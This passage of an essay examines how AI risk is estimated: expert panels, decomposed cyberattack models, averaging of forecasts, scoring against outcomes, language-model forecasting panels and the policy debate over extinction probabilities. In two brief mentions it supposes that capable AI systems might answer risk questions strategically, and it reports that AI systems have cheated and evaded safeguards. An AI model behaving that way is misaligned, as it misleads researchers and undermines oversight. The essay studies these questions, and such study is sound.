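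It also didn't ask how likely the same harms would be from all causes. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina, which had nothing to do with AI, cost more than that in 2005. As AI spreads through the economy, it will play some part in most large accidents and crimes, so an expert might attribute to AI a loss that would have happened anyway. The LEAP panel answered both questions about a much more severe kind of catastrophe. Its experts' median probability by 2050 was 4.2% for any cause and 2% for AI. Asking the MIT panel both questions would show how much of its 10% or 20% is risk that AI adds.

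### Splitting a cyberattack into parts

Another way to limit the influence of an overall impression is to ask experts to judge only the separate parts of a risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

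They first estimated these quantities for a world without useful AI, mostly from records of past attacks. Experts then judged how each one would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. As AI models improve, researchers can check which tasks the models solve and look up the corresponding risk estimates.

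An expert's belief that AI will end badly can still affect each answer, but the expert has to give a specific quantity, such as a number of ransomware gangs, which other experts can challenge. In a small test of this kind of review, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert objected to all three.

If the impression still affects the experts' estimates of the factors, multiplication magnifies the error, as it does with scores for importance and tractability. Overestimating each of the four main factors by 20% would roughly double the estimated damage. Murray and colleagues also warn that a detailed model will leave out some routes to harm that an expert would have included in a broader estimate. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, in which case their combined figures would not describe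 any attack that could actually happen.

The work is also slow, and one model can take up to a month part-time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine rated only one of the nine models, which concerned ransomware attacks on small companies. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. Fatigue may explain some odd answers. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, and another gave a figure three times lower than the one for a world without AI.

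Researchers also have to decide how to combine estimates when experts who give a high answer to one question tend to give a high answer to another. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 10% chance of success each, and another expects 300 with a 30% chance. If analysts multiply each expert's answers first, they get 10 and 90 successful attacks, an average of 50. If they average the answers first, they get 200 attackers with a 20% chance, or 40 successful attacks. Murray and colleagues kept each expert's answers together. Doing so is right if attacks that work better attract more criminals, but it also preserves any general pessimism that raised both of the second expert's answers.

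*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats such links between factors as one of the main unsolved problems in the field. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten factors has 45. Estimating all the links would require still more judgements from the same few experts.

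The workshop's participants also worried that risk models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, and so may give only a lower limit on the danger. Most models describe a single moment, whereas attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but the same ranking of remedies, a government can still learn which remedy to try first.

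### Averaging is a choice

After the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. A plain average of the two is about 10%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds:

√(0.0012/0.9988 × 0.2/0.8) = 0.0173,

which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. The same two opinions can therefore support a headline figure of one in ten or one in sixty.

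The plain average makes sense if one of the groups is right and nobody knows which. If each has an even chance of being right, the overall probability is half of 0.12% plus half of 20%. The geometric mean suits cases where each group has part of the evidence. It also ensures that if both groups learn something that should double the odds, the combined odds double too, which is not true of the plain average.

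The methods also react differently to extreme answers.

| Sceptics | Concerned group | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0012% | 20% | 10.0% | 0.17% |

The sceptics' change from 0.12% to 0.0012% hardly affects the plain average but divides the geometric result by ten. Few people can explain why they would choose one of these tiny numbers over the other, and the choice may depend on whether a survey asks for percentages or odds. The plain average has the opposite weakness, because a few very high answers can dominate it.

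Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that methods based on odds did well on forecasts of world events, especially after an adjustment that pushed the combined answer further from 50%. The adjustment makes sense when forecasters know different things, because each of them is too cautious alone. But in the AI example, adjusting the combined odds by squaring them would lower the answer from 1.7% to 0.03%, and researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes to check whether that is an improvement. They should at least choose the method before they see the answers, and publish the individual answers so that others can combine them differently.

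### Checking against known outcomes

Later scoring of the 2022 forecasting tournament has not shown whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters about 2100, and 38 resolved questions could not have settled this. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 independent disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 5% chance, and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no disasters was 68% if the first forecaster is right and 14% if the second is. The result therefore favours the first by a factor of about five, which would hardly persuade someone with strong reasons for the higher figure. Most of the tournament's resolved questions were not about rare disasters, so they provide even less evidence about who judges small probabilities well.

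Whether short-term accuracy carries over to the long term seems to depend on the subject. In 2023 Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, some looking 25 years ahead. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy declined faster on subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage. This gives some reason to value a good short-term record if it is on the same subject. But there is no history of AI that outperforms people comparable to the long histories of nuclear proliferation and border changes.

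The tournament also rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say about questions that would not resolve for decades. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed this method, called reciprocal scoring, in 2021. It gives people a reason to think carefully about a distant question, but it also rewards them for repeating any mistake they expect others to make.

Tests of causes would be more useful for judging importance ratings. Murray and colleagues hope to predict the results of uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. One of their models also predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to detect it. If the rise doesn't happen, the experts probably overestimated the link between AI's abilities and the number of attacks. Even this test is imperfect,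 because criminals and defenders are also changing their methods for other reasons while AI improves.

When no outcomes are available, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing how much a model's result changes when its inputs do. This can show which judgements matter most. If halving the estimated number of attackers barely changes the ranking of remedies, it does little harm if an expert exaggerates that number. But a stable result may still be wrong, and experts who share a bias can produce a very stable one.

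### Panels of language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which removes much of the burden on human experts. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading models. That July, a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. The table compares the dashboard's first forecasts with the LEAP experts' medians for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity.

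| By | AI catastrophe, models | AI catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, models | Any catastrophe, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts were more pessimistic than the experts', but nobody can yet tell which are closer to the truth. Some of the difference may come from timing, because the models produced their forecasts on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's public warning about extinction, while the experts gave theirs in May and June. Forecasts also varied between models, from 1.5% to 7.5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050.

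The four models are not independent experts, because they all came from OpenAI or Anthropic and probably learned from many of the same books, articles and arguments about AI risk. If human writers have exaggerated or played down the danger, every model may have learned the same error. The benchmark result doesn't rule this out, because the benchmark uses questions whose answers become known soon enough to score.

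The simulated experts in the cyber study may instead have underestimated the risk. Murray and colleagues gave one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five different professional backgrounds and asked it about the same ransomware attacks as the human experts. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes less than a tenth of theirs. The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, as one would expect if they shared errors. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Since models have given more pessimistic answers than experts on one subject and less pessimistic answers on another, researchers can't correct for the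 difference by adjusting the models' answers by a fixed amount.

Jackson and colleagues add that it is somewhat circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is. More capable systems might recognise the purpose of the question and answer strategically. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a forecast from a model than from a human expert, even if the model has the better record.

One advantage of using models to study halo effects is that a researcher can ask a model for its p(doom) in one session and its rating of weak oversight in another, so the first answer cannot directly influence the second. The researcher can also repeat the questions in every possible order, which would be impractical with a human panel. A general impression of AI that the model acquired in training could still affect every session, and the results would show how models answer rather than how human experts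 do. But models would be an inexpensive way to find badly designed questions before human experts spend a month on them.

### Should extinction probabilities inform policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered three ways to justify a probability of extinction by AI. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but there is no good set of events to compare with it. The second is to calculate the risk from well-tested physics, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is subjective judgement, but nobody can show that a forecaster is good at judging events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of these probabilities, and should prefer policies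 that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have used expert estimates of unprecedented accidents before. As Jackson and colleagues describe, the American nuclear regulator published a study in 1975 that estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking the disaster down into smaller failures. But engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail and had data on many of the parts. General-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed, so the comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor at least as much as it does their critics.

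Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, takes extinction seriously but sympathises with the demand for scientific support. Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes some useful evidence because looser rules would let in a great deal of bad evidence. If policymakers stopped insisting on scientific support, they would, in Cotra's view, be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI laws. However, reaching a consensus under such standards is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus.

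Cotra fears that AI will not allow that much time. METR found in a randomised trial that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to study the tools from late 2025, the experiment failed because participants left or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards, since they can now study many real examples of AI systems cheating and evading safeguards.

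The two sides therefore agree that current extinction probabilities are speculative, but they disagree about how dangerous it is to wait for better estimates. A high p(doom) makes waiting look reckless, but Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this argument assumes the probability in dispute.

Some decisions depend less on that number than the argument suggests. Suppose a law would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If the risk is 20%, the law would save 164 million of today's 8.2 billion people in expectation. If it is 0.12%, the law would still save about a million, which would justify a considerable cost. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that such arithmetic can make almost any guess about extinction look urgent. The "tenth" is also a guess, based on a judgement about causes, and if the law would not reduce the risk, it would save no one at either level of risk.

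Jackson and colleagues argue that different uses of a risk model need different strengths of evidence. When MIT's researchers call a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable, their conclusion depends on the size of the estimate, so a shared bias that doubled every estimate could change it. The same bias would not change the order of the 24 risks, so a government could still use the ranking to decide where to start, but only if the bias affects every risk equally. Experts can compare their estimates of ransomware with police and insurance records, but they have little to check their ratings of weak oversight against, so their general impression of AI could distort those ratings more.
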